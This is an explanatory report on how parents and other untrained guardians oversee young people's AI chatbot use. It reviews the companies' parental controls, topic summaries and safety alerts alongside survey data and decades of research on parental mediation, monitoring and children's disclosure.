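# Parents and other non-expert guardians as overseers of AI chatbots

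## How a guardian comes to oversee a chatbot

Companies that make AI chatbots now ask parents to help oversee their teenagers' conversations with the chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, change the teenager's settings and receive warnings. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) announces a feature that shows parents which subjects their teenagers raise with the company's assistant, Meta AI. Adults can have an overseer too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify if it sees signs of danger.

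A guardian here is a parent, carer or chosen contact whom a company asks to watch over someone's chatbot use, and who has no training in AI or mental health. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well parents supervise the use of television, the internet and phones, so there is a fair amount of evidence on whether untrained people can do this job, although most of it concerns these older media.

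The case for involving guardians starts with how chatbots differ from web pages. A web filter can block a page because the page stays the same for everyone who visits it. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* that a chatbot has no such fixed pages. Its conversations are private and open-ended, and the same question can bring a different answer each time, so nobody can inspect them all in advance.

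The guardian also knows the child. One test conversation that Driscoll and colleagues selected from those generated by an AI model begins with a child asking whether it is all right to climb on the roof to see the stars better. The question alone doesn't show whether the child understands the danger. A parent would know whether the child is six or sixteen, and whether the roof is flat. For the same reason, OpenAI expects parents to follow up on its warnings. Its stated aim, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025), is to tell parents enough to start a conversation with their teenager while respecting the teenager's privacy.

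Lawmakers have a further reason to rely on parents. Livingstone and Helsper (2008) observed in *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use* that as governments find media harder to regulate, public policy puts more weight on what parents do at home. They were writing about websites and chat rooms, but the observation applies at least as well to chatbots. OpenAI, for example, drew up its parental controls with input from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

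### How many young people use chatbots

In March 2026 the research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. The resulting report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 67% had used a chatbot. The share was 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds, 71% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds.

Other surveys give somewhat different totals because their questions and participants differ. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises a second census, in which 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI in their free time and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages in schools and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens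 and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Most of this use is for schoolwork or fun, which few guardians need to worry about. But in the March census, 37% of the young people who use AI of any kind had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. When asked where they would turn first with such problems, 56% of all those surveyed chose a trusted adult and only 5% chose a chatbot. The chatbot's share rose to 16% among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, who are the children a guardian would most want to hear from.

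Many parents do not know that their teenager uses chatbots. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,458 US teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. In the survey, 64% of the teenagers reported using chatbots, but only 51% of the parents thought their own teenager did, and about three in ten were unsure.

### Three tools and four kinds of supervision

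The companies offer guardians three tools. Parental controls are settings that a guardian can change for a child's account. In ChatGPT, a parent can set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, or switch off voice mode, memory and image generation. A topic summary is a report of the subjects a child discussed, without the messages. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a summary that covers the last seven days, lists at most ten topics and is also visible to the teenager. A parent might see "Health and Wellbeing" and, one level down, "mental health", but nothing more specific. A safety alert is a message telling a guardian that a conversation may indicate serious danger, such as suicide or self-harm.

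All three usually require a linked account, meaning a child's account that the child and guardian have agreed to connect. In ChatGPT, either can send the invitation. The teenager can later break the link, and OpenAI then tells the parent.

Researchers have their own vocabulary for what parents do about media, and it is older than any of these products. They call the whole of it parental mediation. Four kinds matter for chatbots:

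- Restrictive mediation means rules or technical limits on time, content or features. A parent who sets quiet hours in ChatGPT is restricting.
- Active mediation means talking with a child about what they see and do. Meta publishes questions to help parents begin, and Meta suggests that a parent who has noticed a topic ask what has been on the teenager's mind in that area.
- Co-use means using the medium together, as when a parent and child sit down and put a homework question to a chatbot.
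- Monitoring means checking what a child has done, for instance by opening a topic summary on Sunday evening.

Livingstone and Helsper trace these categories to research on television. By the end of the 1990s, that research had sorted parents' efforts into restriction, active mediation and "co-viewing", which meant watching together without necessarily discussing the programme. To see whether the scheme held for the internet, they used a British survey from early 2004 and ran a factor analysis on 24 things parents might do. This statistical method groups practices that tend to occur in the same families.

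Four groups emerged, which differ slightly from the list above. Talking and sitting together merged into one group, "active co-use". Livingstone and Helsper reasoned that a family can watch television in near silence, but two people at one computer will probably talk about what they are doing. Restriction split into two groups: bans on activities such as email and chat rooms, and technical limits such as filters. The fourth group was monitoring, which was not in the television scheme. Later researchers have divided the groups differently, so two studies of "active mediation" may have measured rather different behaviour.

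The companies' tools cover this scheme unevenly. Parental controls restrict use. Topic summaries and alerts are both forms of monitoring, though with alerts the software does the checking and the guardian hears only about what it flags. For active mediation, the companies offer advice and sample questions, and for co-use they offer no tool. Parents seem to want the alerts. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents a dozen invented conversations between children and chatbots, and most wanted real-time notice when their child raised a sensitive or potentially concerning subject. However, the sample was small, the parents were reacting to single exchanges, and parents who want alerts may not be able to use them.

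### The chain of oversight

For an alert to help a child in danger, five things have to go right, one after another.

The guardian must have linked an account to the child's, and the dangerous conversation must take place in the child's account. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so the 9- to 12-year-olds in the census should have no account to link. A child with a linked account can still use ChatGPT without signing in, and 44% of young AI users in the census said they use AI on a school computer or tablet.

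Next, the company's software must detect the danger. A detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags. The alert must then reach the guardian in time. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, one alert reached the parent's account three days after the first message that signalled a crisis.

The guardian must also understand the message and then respond in a way that helps. The guardian's knowledge of the child ought to matter most at this step, but the step can also go badly wrong. One of the fictional teenagers in the Institute's tests lived with an abusive father, who would be the one to receive a parental alert.

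This example uses invented numbers to show how losses build up along the chain. Suppose 1,000 teenagers have dangerous conversations with a chatbot, and each step succeeds at the rate in the table. The last row combines understanding and action.

| Step | Invented success rate | Cases still on track, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian has linked the account | 10% | 100 |
| Software detects the danger | 80% | 80 |
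| Message arrives in time | 70% | 56 |
| Guardian understands it and takes useful action | 50% | 28 |

Multiplying the rates (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50) gives 0.028, so alerts help in 2.8% of dangerous cases. The other 972 of the 1,000 teenagers get no help this way, even though no rate after the first looks terrible. A perfect detector would raise the result only to 3.5%, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 5.6%. Even if every step after linking worked perfectly, the result could not exceed 10%. The true rate of linking therefore matters a great deal, but the companies have disclosed little about it. Meta reports that the number of US teenagers under its supervision more than doubled in a year, without giving the number.

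Multiplying the rates is only correct if each rate describes the cases that passed the previous step. Using averages for all families can mislead, because the steps may not be independent. Parents who link accounts are probably not a random sample of parents. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of parents in higher-income households had talked with their teenager about chatbots, against 43% in households earning under $30,000. Their finding is about talking rather than linking accounts, but the two are probably related.

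Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of families are attentive. Of these, 18% link accounts, and 75% of those who receive an alert act usefully on it. In the less attentive half, the figures are 2% and 25%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, as in the table, but alerts now help in 3.9% of dangerous cases, and almost all of those teenagers live in attentive families. If three quarters of the dangerous conversations happen in the less attentive half, alerts help in only 2.1% of cases. The same average rates can produce quite different results, depending on which families link accounts and which teenagers are in trouble.

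The chain follows only teenagers who are in danger, but a detector will also flag some who are safe. The share of alerts that concern a teenager in danger is called the positive predictive value. If it is low, guardians may learn to ignore alerts, so a company that makes its detector more sensitive could strengthen the second link in the chain but weaken the last.

Guardians can also help without alerts. Parents notice a change in mood or an uneaten dinner on their own. Settings can block some harmful material before a child sees it. Children also sometimes tell an adult what they have seen, which researchers call disclosure. In the March census, of the chatbot users who had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, 33% told a trusted adult the last time it happened and 53% did not. The 2.8% is therefore an estimate for alerts alone, and some of those 28 teenagers would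 have had a parent's help anyway.

### How to read a correlation

Much of the research on parental mediation reports its results as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is negative if children with more rules tend to run into fewer risks, positive if they tend to run into more, and zero if there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance, a measure of how much people differ from one another, that the two things have in common. In Livingstone and Helsper's survey, the correlation between a parent's ban on chat rooms and the child's use of them was −0.23. The square is about 0.05, so the ban statistically accounts for about 5% of the variance in chat room use.

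A small share of variance can still matter. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20% of 1,000 children with a rule are harmed, compared with 30% of 1,000 children without one. The correlation between having a rule and being harmed is only about −0.12, and its square, the share of variance explained, is just over 1%. If the rule caused the difference, it prevented harm to 100 children.

Supervision may reduce harm, which lowers the correlation between the two, but trouble may also prompt parents to supervise, which raises it. Livingstone and Helsper found a probable case of the second effect. Children whose parents reported banning them from giving out personal information online were slightly more likely to have given it out (*r* = +0.11). The ban is unlikely to have caused the behaviour, and the researchers suggested that some parents had imposed it after finding out. The two effects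 can cancel out, so a correlation near zero does not show that supervision is useless.

A third factor can also produce a correlation. Older teenagers in the survey had fewer rules and met more risks online, which would make rules look protective even if they had no effect. Livingstone and Helsper therefore first controlled for the child's age, gender, internet use and skills, which together explained 28% of the variance in online risk. Adding all forms of parental mediation raised that figure by at most one percentage point, although bans on interacting with others online were still associated with somewhat lower risk.

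Research on chatbots also has difficulty separating cause from effect. In the JED Foundation's survey, students who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's vice president of research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks both may be true. A child's distress could also lead to oversight, if a parent starts checking topic summaries because the child seems unhappy. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to follow the same families over time or, better, give a tool to some families at random and compare them with the rest.

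## What meta-analyses of parental mediation found

Surveys of parental mediation often contradict one another, so several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses, which average the correlations across studies and give larger studies more weight. The studies in this section cover television, games, phones and the internet, and none measured chatbot use.

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) pooled 57 studies. It analysed restriction, active mediation and co-viewing separately, across four outcomes: media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. Children with more rules scored slightly lower on the four outcomes combined (*r* = −0.06), and children whose parents watched with them scored slightly higher (*r* = +0.09). Active mediation had no significant correlation overall, but it was associated with slightly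 less aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour when each outcome was analysed separately.

The figure for co-viewing does not necessarily mean that watching together harms children, because media use is one of the four outcomes, and children in a family that watches television together every evening will watch more television. *Measuring Parental Behavior towards Children's Use of Media and Screen-Devices* points out that most of the media time in these studies was television. An earlier version of the analysis, Collier's master's thesis (2015), drew on 69 studies and also found no overall average larger than 0.09.

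Chen and Shi (2019), in *Reducing Harm From Media*, pooled 122 correlations from 52 studies with 74,159 participants and looked separately at the time children spend on media and the risks they encounter there. Restriction did more than active mediation to reduce time, whereas active mediation and co-use did more than restriction to reduce risks such as cyberbullying and sexual content. This fits with the earlier result for co-viewing, since a parent who watches with a child may not reduce viewing time but may well affect what the child watches.

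A third group of researchers, Lukavská, Hrabec and colleagues (2022), studied problematic internet use in *The associations of adolescent problematic internet use with parenting*. They defined it as being unable to resist online activities despite their bad consequences, and included compulsive gaming and smartphone use. They kept 40 of 134 reports. Some of these measured mediation, and others measured parenting in general: warmth (being responsive and supportive), control (expectations, supervision and discipline) or the combination of the two, which psychologists call authoritative parenting.

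| Pooled by | What parents do | Outcome | *r* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | Restriction | All four outcomes | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Collier and colleagues | Co-viewing | All four outcomes | +0.09 | 0.8% |
| Collier and colleagues | Active mediation | Aggression | −0.08 | 0.6% |
| Collier and colleagues | Active mediation | Sexual behaviour | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Collier and colleagues | Active mediation | Substance use | −0.11 | 1.2% |
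| Lukavská and colleagues | Warmth | Problematic internet use | −0.17 | 2.9% |
| Lukavská and colleagues | Authoritative parenting | Problematic internet use | −0.12 | 1.4% |
| Lukavská and colleagues | General control | Problematic internet use | −0.10 | 1.0% |
| Lukavská and colleagues | Active mediation | Problematic internet use | −0.02 (not significant) | Under 0.1% |
| Lukavská and colleagues | Restriction | Problematic internet use | +0.01 (not significant) | Under 0.1% |

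These are all small, though the figure for substance use is close to the correlation in the earlier invented example, where a rule spared 100 of 1,000 children from harm. The bigger doubt about the pooled figures is whether the parents' behaviour caused the differences.

Warmth did better than either kind of mediation. A systematic review, *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, similarly found more consistent evidence for affection and responsiveness than for rules or guidance about the internet. The comparison is a little unfair to mediation, though, because psychologists have well-tested questionnaires for warmth, while many studies of mediation used questions that the researchers had written themselves and never validated. Warmth also describes a whole relationship, which a child's compulsive gaming could damage. The 95% confidence interval for the restriction average runs from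 −0.10 to +0.11, so rules could on average help or hurt a little.

The reviews disagree on whether active mediation is linked to less media time. Collier's team found no link, but a meta-analysis by Fam and colleagues (2022), cited by Lukavská and colleagues, found a weak one. Both found that restriction went with slightly less media time. Tan and colleagues (2025) combined 88 studies from 2008 to 2024, the largest pool so far. According to Wang's summary in *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (2026), they found that positive mediation was the strategy most closely tied to children doing well online, and that co-use gave the most protection against doing badly. Tan and colleagues concluded that no single approach suits every purpose.

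### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have not settled what the strategies are. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?* cites a review of ten questionnaires on parental mediation, which found no consistent support for sorting the strategies into two types, three types or any other number. The labels can also mislead. *A different(ial) perspective* (Fikkers, 2016), a doctoral thesis on media violence, describes a study that measured "parental monitoring" with nine questions about setting limits and two about discussion, so the study provides no evidence on checking a child's messages.

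It also matters who fills in the questionnaire. Parents and children describe the same household differently, and a child may never have taken in a rule that a parent remembers announcing. *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being*, a 2026 conference paper that also pools 88 studies, found that the size of the correlations varied with the source of the data. When children answer all the questions, a teenager who is having a bad month may describe both their parents and their own life more gloomily, which would produce a correlation even if the parents had no effect.

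Some parents react to trouble that has already begun. *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction* reports a survey that analysed five kinds of mediation in the same statistical model. Adolescents whose parents monitored them more had higher levels of internet addiction (a standardised coefficient of +0.185, where zero means no link). Those whose parents talked with them more had lower levels (−0.214). The first figure could mean that monitoring makes teenagers more secretive, or that worried parents check more. The second is also ambiguous, because it is easier to have a friendly talk about the internet with a child who is not addicted to it.

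The child's age can reverse a result. In samples of adolescents over 14, Lukavská and colleagues found that more restriction went with more problematic use. Teenagers may rebel against rules they would have accepted at 10. It is at least as plausible that the problematic use led to the restriction. Parents usually relax their rules as children grow up, so those who still have strict rules for a 16-year-old may be responding to an existing problem. Chen and Shi likewise found that the effects of restriction and active mediation varied with age, medium, type of risk and culture. The conference paper found no effect of age, but it looked only at positive outcomes.

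Most of the pooled studies were also cross-sectional, meaning that they questioned each family only once.

### Following the same families over time

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study has followed almost 12,000 American children since 2016. *Associations between media parenting practices and early adolescent screen use* (Nagata, Paul and colleagues, 2024) analysed a single year of its data, on 10,048 adolescents aged 12 and 13. About two thirds of the parents tracked their child's screen time during the week, and three quarters limited it. Each extra point on a four-point scale of limiting was associated with 1.3 fewer hours of screen time a day and fewer signs of problematic use of social media, games and phones.

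A second team, Nagata, Sportsman and colleagues (2026), used data from the study's later years. In *Prospective associations between media parenting practices and adolescent video game use*, they related what parents reported in the third year to how much 7,407 adolescents gamed one and two years later. They adjusted for how much each adolescent gamed at the start. This rules out the simplest form of the reverse explanation, in which heavy gaming at the start accounts for both the parents' behaviour and the later gaming.

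Limits and monitoring still predicted less play, but the differences were small. Adolescents played an average of roughly three and a half to four hours per weekend day. They later played about 8 minutes less for each extra point of limiting and about 4 minutes less for each extra point of monitoring. Limits also led to 10% lower odds of playing mature-rated games such as *Grand Theft Auto* more often, and monitoring led to 6% lower odds. For a teenager with a 48% chance of playing such games at all, 10% lower odds would mean a chance of about 45%.

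Neither practice had a significant link with later problematic gaming in the whole sample, although boys whose parents monitored more reported very slightly less of it. In the earlier, cross-sectional paper, limits were associated with less problematic gaming. The difference was 0.49 points on a total score for six questions, or about 0.08 points per question. In the later paper it was 0.01 points per question, indistinguishable from zero. The samples differ somewhat, because the first included only adolescents who played games, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for initial levels of problematic gaming.

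*Parental Technoference and Child Problematic Media Use*, a meta-analysis of studies on parents whose own devices interrupt their time with their children, also found larger effects in cross-sectional studies than in longitudinal ones.

There are two reasons to think that the later paper understates what parents achieve. One is that adjusting for the starting point also removes whatever the parents had already achieved by then. A boy whose parents have limited his gaming since he was eight plays little at 13 and little at 15, and the model gives his parents no credit for the first part. The other is measurement error. A questionnaire's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, describes how consistently its questions measure the same thing, and the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

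observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure).

The reliability was 0.64 for the questions on parenting and 0.87 for those on problematic gaming. The square root of their product is about 0.75, so measurement error would shrink a true correlation of −0.10 to −0.075. Correcting for this is worthwhile, but it would not make a negligible effect large.

Other family habits mattered about as much as the rules. For each point higher that families scored on using screens at meals, adolescents later played about 10 minutes more per weekend day. The increase was about the same for parents' use of screen time as a reward or punishment. Taking the console away for bad behaviour restricts its use, but this kind of restriction was associated with more gaming later.

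### Trials of programmes for parents

Few studies have randomly assigned families to programmes for parents. *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices in Safeguarding Children's Digital Activities* (Zgambo, 2025) searched seven databases for studies of programmes that teach parents to keep children safe with digital technology. It found eleven studies, six of them randomised. The programmes lasted from a single session to nine weeks and dealt mainly with screen time, cyberbullying and gaming. No study followed families for more than four months.

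Five of the randomised trials, with 1,091 participants, measured children's screen time. On average, the programmes reduced it by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.85). If screen time follows a bell curve, the average child in a programme had less screen time than about 68% of children who weren't in one. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.23, which is stronger than any in the table above. These trials are also the best evidence in this section that parents can change their children's media use.

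The trials' estimates varied widely, however, from a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations to one of 1.22. The smallest came from a trial that compared the programme with standard care, and the largest from one that compared it with a waiting list. Only two of the six randomised trials clearly kept participants from knowing which group they were in. Parents who have just finished a course on screen time know what answer the researchers hope for, which could bias their reports. The three non-randomised studies of screen time add nothing useful because their pooled confidence interval runs from a huge reduction to an even larger increase.

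After the programmes, parents knew more about digital safety. In one small trial, parents who attended a single session on cyberbullying were more inclined to tell their child to save the evidence and talk to an adult. The studies found less evidence that parents changed what they did. A Belgian programme had no significant effect on rules about television or gaming, how much parents monitored gaming, or how often they explained their reasons. In a study of 64 families, adolescents reported no significant change in cyberbullying after their parents took a five-week programme. These studies were small enough to miss a modest benefit. Zgambo also notes that none of the eleven studies measured certain outcomes that parents fear most, including grooming and exposure to inappropriate content.

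Fikkers reviews five older experiments on active mediation, which tested whether an adult's comments about violence on screen make children less aggressive afterwards. One, from 2004, found no reduction. The others found a reduction only among boys, only among 10-year-olds and not 5-year-olds, or only while the adult who had made the comments was still in the room. A researcher usually played the parent, and a stranger's remark on one afternoon is a poor substitute for years of conversation at home. The comments changed what children thought of the violence more reliably than they changed behaviour.

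### Giving reasons and using force

Most questionnaires would record three households as identical if the parents all set the same quiet hours in ChatGPT. But one parent might explain that the teenager has been sleeping badly and ask what time would be fair, another might set the hours after a shouting match, and a third might give up on them after two days.

In *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale* (2013), Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested a questionnaire on 761 children aged 10 to 14. It measures how often parents restrict or discuss media, and in what style. The style is autonomy-supportive if parents give reasons and take the child's view seriously, and controlling if they get angry, threaten punishment or dismiss the child's opinion. Restriction can also be inconsistent, as when a child knows that a forbidden game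 will be allowed again in a few days.

The idea comes from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, which holds that people accept a rule as their own when they understand it and feel they had some say in it. A rule imposed by force may provoke reactance, the urge to win back a lost freedom by doing what is forbidden. The risk should be greatest in adolescence, when many young people regard their media use as their own business. CcaM, the research centre where Valkenburg works, reports that restriction with reasons was associated with less family conflict and more helpful behaviour towards others.

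Fikkers put the idea to a harder test. The study questioned 942 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart, about violent television and games and about their own aggression towards other adolescents. At the first interview the styles differed a good deal:

| Style of restriction | Correlation with violent media use | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | −0.31 | −0.15 |
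| Controlling | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| Inconsistent | +0.27 | +0.24 |

The first figure corresponds to almost 10% of the variance, far more than any of the pooled correlations does. Researchers who average the three styles together could easily get a number near zero, which may partly explain why restriction looks so weak in the meta-analyses.

A year later, however, no style of restriction in Fikkers's model predicted a change in how much violent media the adolescents used, so none predicted a change in aggression by that route. Active mediation, in either style, did not alter the link between violent media and aggression at any point. Fikkers suggests that a year may be too long a gap because parents and adolescents renegotiate their rules within months. Fikkers also suggests that parents set rules partly in response to what their children already watch. As in the American cohort, a rule that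 had been working for years before the first interview would not produce a further change after it.

The adolescents described their parents' style themselves, so the questionnaire may partly measure the warmth of the relationship, which had the best results in the pooled data. A teenager who gets on well with their mother will probably remember her explaining her rules, while one who always fights with her will remember her anger. An aggressive child may also drive a patient parent to shout. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some parents learn to give reasons for the same rules that other parents simply impose.

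Other studies point the same way without settling the matter. *Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use* cites evidence that adolescents whose parents use the autonomy-supportive style have less anxiety and depression than those whose parents use the controlling one. Wang describes a Swiss study of 717 adolescents in which those with moderately mediating parents felt least free. Those whose parents enforced rules and were also closely engaged felt freer, so teenagers do not necessarily experience a clear rule as a loss of freedom. Giving reasons takes a parent little effort, and none of these studies suggests that it does harm, so it is reasonable to try despite the weak longitudinal evidence.

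### Which strategies work, and at what age

Restriction has the best support for reducing the time children spend on media. The meta-analyses, the American cohort and the trials all point towards a reduction, though it ranges from a few minutes a day in the cohort to a substantial amount in the better trials. Talking with children about media and using it together look better than rules for reducing risks such as cyberbullying and sexual content, but the evidence comes mainly from surveys. Neither rules nor talk about media has shown much effect on compulsive use, and a warm relationship between parent and child is a better predictor of less compulsive use. A company should therefore not expect a time limit alone to do much about compulsive chatbot use.

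Parents rarely use just one strategy, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. Wang analysed surveys of pupils in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal from 2021 to 2023. Pupils who reported more rules also tended to report more encouragement and advice (*r* = 0.40), and the families fell into three groups by how much the parents did overall. About 40% of the pupils had disengaged parents, who did little of either, 35% had moderately involved parents, and 24% had parents who did a lot of both. Pupils with disengaged parents had the lowest wellbeing, while the other two groups differed much less from each other. Whether parents are involved at all may therefore matter more than how intensively they are involved. But the disengaged parents may also have been distant in other ways, and Wang had only the pupils' own accounts.

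Parents do less as their children get older. Over the two years, the share of disengaged parents grew by between 12 and 25 percentage points, depending on the country. Only about 2% of pupils with disengaged parents had highly active parents a year later. The exact figures are uncertain because fewer than half of the pupils in the first survey were still taking part in the third, but the disengaged share rose in all six countries. Wang recommends reaching parents when their children are 10 to 13, before they withdraw. OpenAI's linked accounts become available at 13, as that period ends.

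Rules seem to work better for younger children. Among children over 14, the pooled data show no sign that restriction prevents compulsive use, and parents who set limits at that age probably gain more by explaining them. Most of the tools companies have built for guardians are for this age group.

Topic summaries and safety alerts, however, are forms of monitoring, and the meta-analyses provide little evidence about monitoring. Collier's team and Chen and Shi both pooled findings on restriction, active mediation and shared use, and Lukavská's team left monitoring out. The American cohort did measure it, with questions about whether parents keep track of their child's screen time, but parents can do that without learning what the child is watching or whom the child is talking to.

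## The Swedish studies of how parents know what their children do

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied "parental monitoring" as a protection against delinquency. They defined it as paying attention to where children are and what they are doing. Many studies found that well-monitored teenagers got into less trouble, and television advertisements urged parents to keep track of their children.

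However, most of these studies had not measured what parents did. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall's *A Historical Overview of the Field*, a typical questionnaire asked teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about their activities. A parent whose child likes to talk can score well on that question without checking anything.

### Where parents' knowledge comes from

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, questioned 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured three possible sources of knowledge separately:

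- Disclosure comes from the child, unasked.
- Asking, which researchers call solicitation, means that parents question the child or other people, such as the child's friends.
- Control means rules that require the child to say where they are going and with whom. It is narrower than the "general control" in the research on problematic internet use, which included discipline.

Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. This disclosure was also the factor most closely linked to delinquency, which the researchers measured as norm-breaking and contact with the police. Both results held for boys and girls, for children's and parents' answers, and for children with and without behaviour problems. In a companion paper the same year, Kerr and Stattin extended the argument to children's adjustment more generally. Brown and Bakken (2010) note that more asking and more control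 by parents were associated with worse adjustment. Here too, parents may have asked more questions because their children were already in trouble.

Stattin and Kerr concluded that tracking and surveillance are not the best advice to give parents. The title of a version for Swedish doctors, *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), suggests that candour protects children. But delinquency may also make children less candid, since a 14-year-old who spent the afternoon shoplifting has a reason not to talk about it. The finding about where parents' knowledge comes from is therefore firmer than the one about how candour affects children.

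Later studies largely confirmed that parents depend on their children telling them things. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall review research from the United States, Chile and the Philippines in which parents who tried to monitor their children did not always learn anything. Some Chilean adolescents told their parents virtually everything even though the parents had not been actively monitoring them. Asking and control may still add to what parents know. In *Aspects of parent-adolescent relationship*, which covers 550 Swedish parents and their children, disclosure, asking and control all predicted parents' knowledge, and disclosure was the strongest predictor. In *Structural relations between sources of parental knowledge, feelings of being overly controlled*, based on 1,520 Swedish 13-year-olds, disclosure and control contributed to parents' knowledge but asking did not.

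### Hiding things is different from not mentioning them

The Swedish disclosure questionnaire mixed two kinds of behaviour, telling parents things and keeping secrets from them. In the five-question version that Dutch researchers used, three questions cover whether children talk to their parents about school and friends, and two cover whether they keep secrets about their free time, evenings and weekends. A child who doesn't mention a bad mark may have forgotten to because there was happier news to tell, or may be deliberately hiding it.

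In *What parents don't know and how it may affect their children*, Frijns, Keijsers and colleagues (2010) analysed secrecy and disclosure separately. They questioned 309 Dutch adolescents from two-parent families every year for four years, starting at about age 13. Secrecy and disclosure were only moderately related (*r* between −0.29 and −0.47). In a model that included both, adolescents who kept more secrets reported slightly more delinquency a year later, in all three intervals (standardised coefficients of 0.08 to 0.18). Disclosure did not predict delinquency. Delinquency also predicted more secrecy in two of the three intervals, so secrecy and delinquency may increase each other.

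The benefit that Stattin and Kerr saw in candour may therefore come mostly from the absence of secrecy. But the comparison is somewhat biased towards finding an effect of secrecy, because the secrecy questions are about evenings and weekends, when teenagers have more chances to get into trouble, while the disclosure questions are mostly about school.

The results for depression are more relevant to a chatbot's safety alerts. Secrecy at 13 predicted more symptoms of depression a year later (0.19), and adolescents with more symptoms at 13 told their parents slightly less a year later (−0.16). Neither link appeared in later years. The second link is weak evidence that parents may hear less from a child who is becoming unhappy.

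Tilton-Weaver and Marshall also object that only one question in the Swedish questionnaire established whether children were willing to tell their parents things. A girl who reports on her school day every afternoon may do so because her father always asks, in which case the questionnaire wrongly attributes what he learns to her willingness to tell him.

### Whether asking and control help

Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler replied to the Swedish papers in 2004 with data from a study of US high school students whose measure of monitoring Stattin and Kerr had criticised. According to Brown and Bakken, they relabelled the old "monitoring" measure as knowledge and added a measure of how much parents tried to know. They still found a role for parents. According to innovations-report's *Parents’ ability to discourage adolescent problem behavior* (2004), a summary of their paper, control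 strongly predicted whether adolescents had the opportunity and inclination to misbehave, and warmth was sometimes not enough. Parents' efforts to monitor were also associated with less problem behaviour, but did not predict how that behaviour changed over time.

Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, who were themselves among the early critics of the monitoring research, object that Fletcher's team measured monitoring and knowledge at the same moment, so the data cannot show that one led to the other. Studies that followed families for longer have given mixed results:

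- In Sweden, more monitoring did not predict less delinquency later, according to a project report for a research foundation, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Bortom föräldraskap*. Parents' angry outbursts, coldness and rejection did predict more of it.
- In the Netherlands, parents of 13- to 16-year-olds relaxed their control as delinquency rose and disclosure fell.
- In the United States, mothers' questions predicted a fall in delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised, and among those who doubted their parents' right to set rules.

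The American result is evidence that asking can be useful. Children who doubt their parents' authority probably don't volunteer much information.

By far the largest body of evidence concerns alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and other drugs. *Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents* (Pinquart and Reeg, 2025) combines 571 studies with about two million participants. For the studies that followed families over time, it also pools results on whether parenting predicted a later change in substance use and whether substance use predicted a later change in parenting.

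| What the studies measured | Correlation with substance use | Predicting later change in substance use | Substance use predicting later change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Parents' knowledge | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Control | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Asking | −0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.06 |

The first column shows the order Stattin and Kerr would have expected, although teenagers whose parents ask more use somewhat fewer substances. The second column is better evidence about cause, but its figures are very small. Control predicts later substance use about as well as disclosure does, which supports Fletcher's side of the argument. Although asking looks useless, its 95% confidence interval (−0.06 to +0.02) overlaps with that for disclosure (−0.14 to −0.04), so I would not put much weight on the ranking.

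The last column shows that parents of teenagers who use substances tend to control them less later. In a one-off survey, this makes control look more protective than it is. Some parents may give up, or may know less because their child has stopped talking to them.

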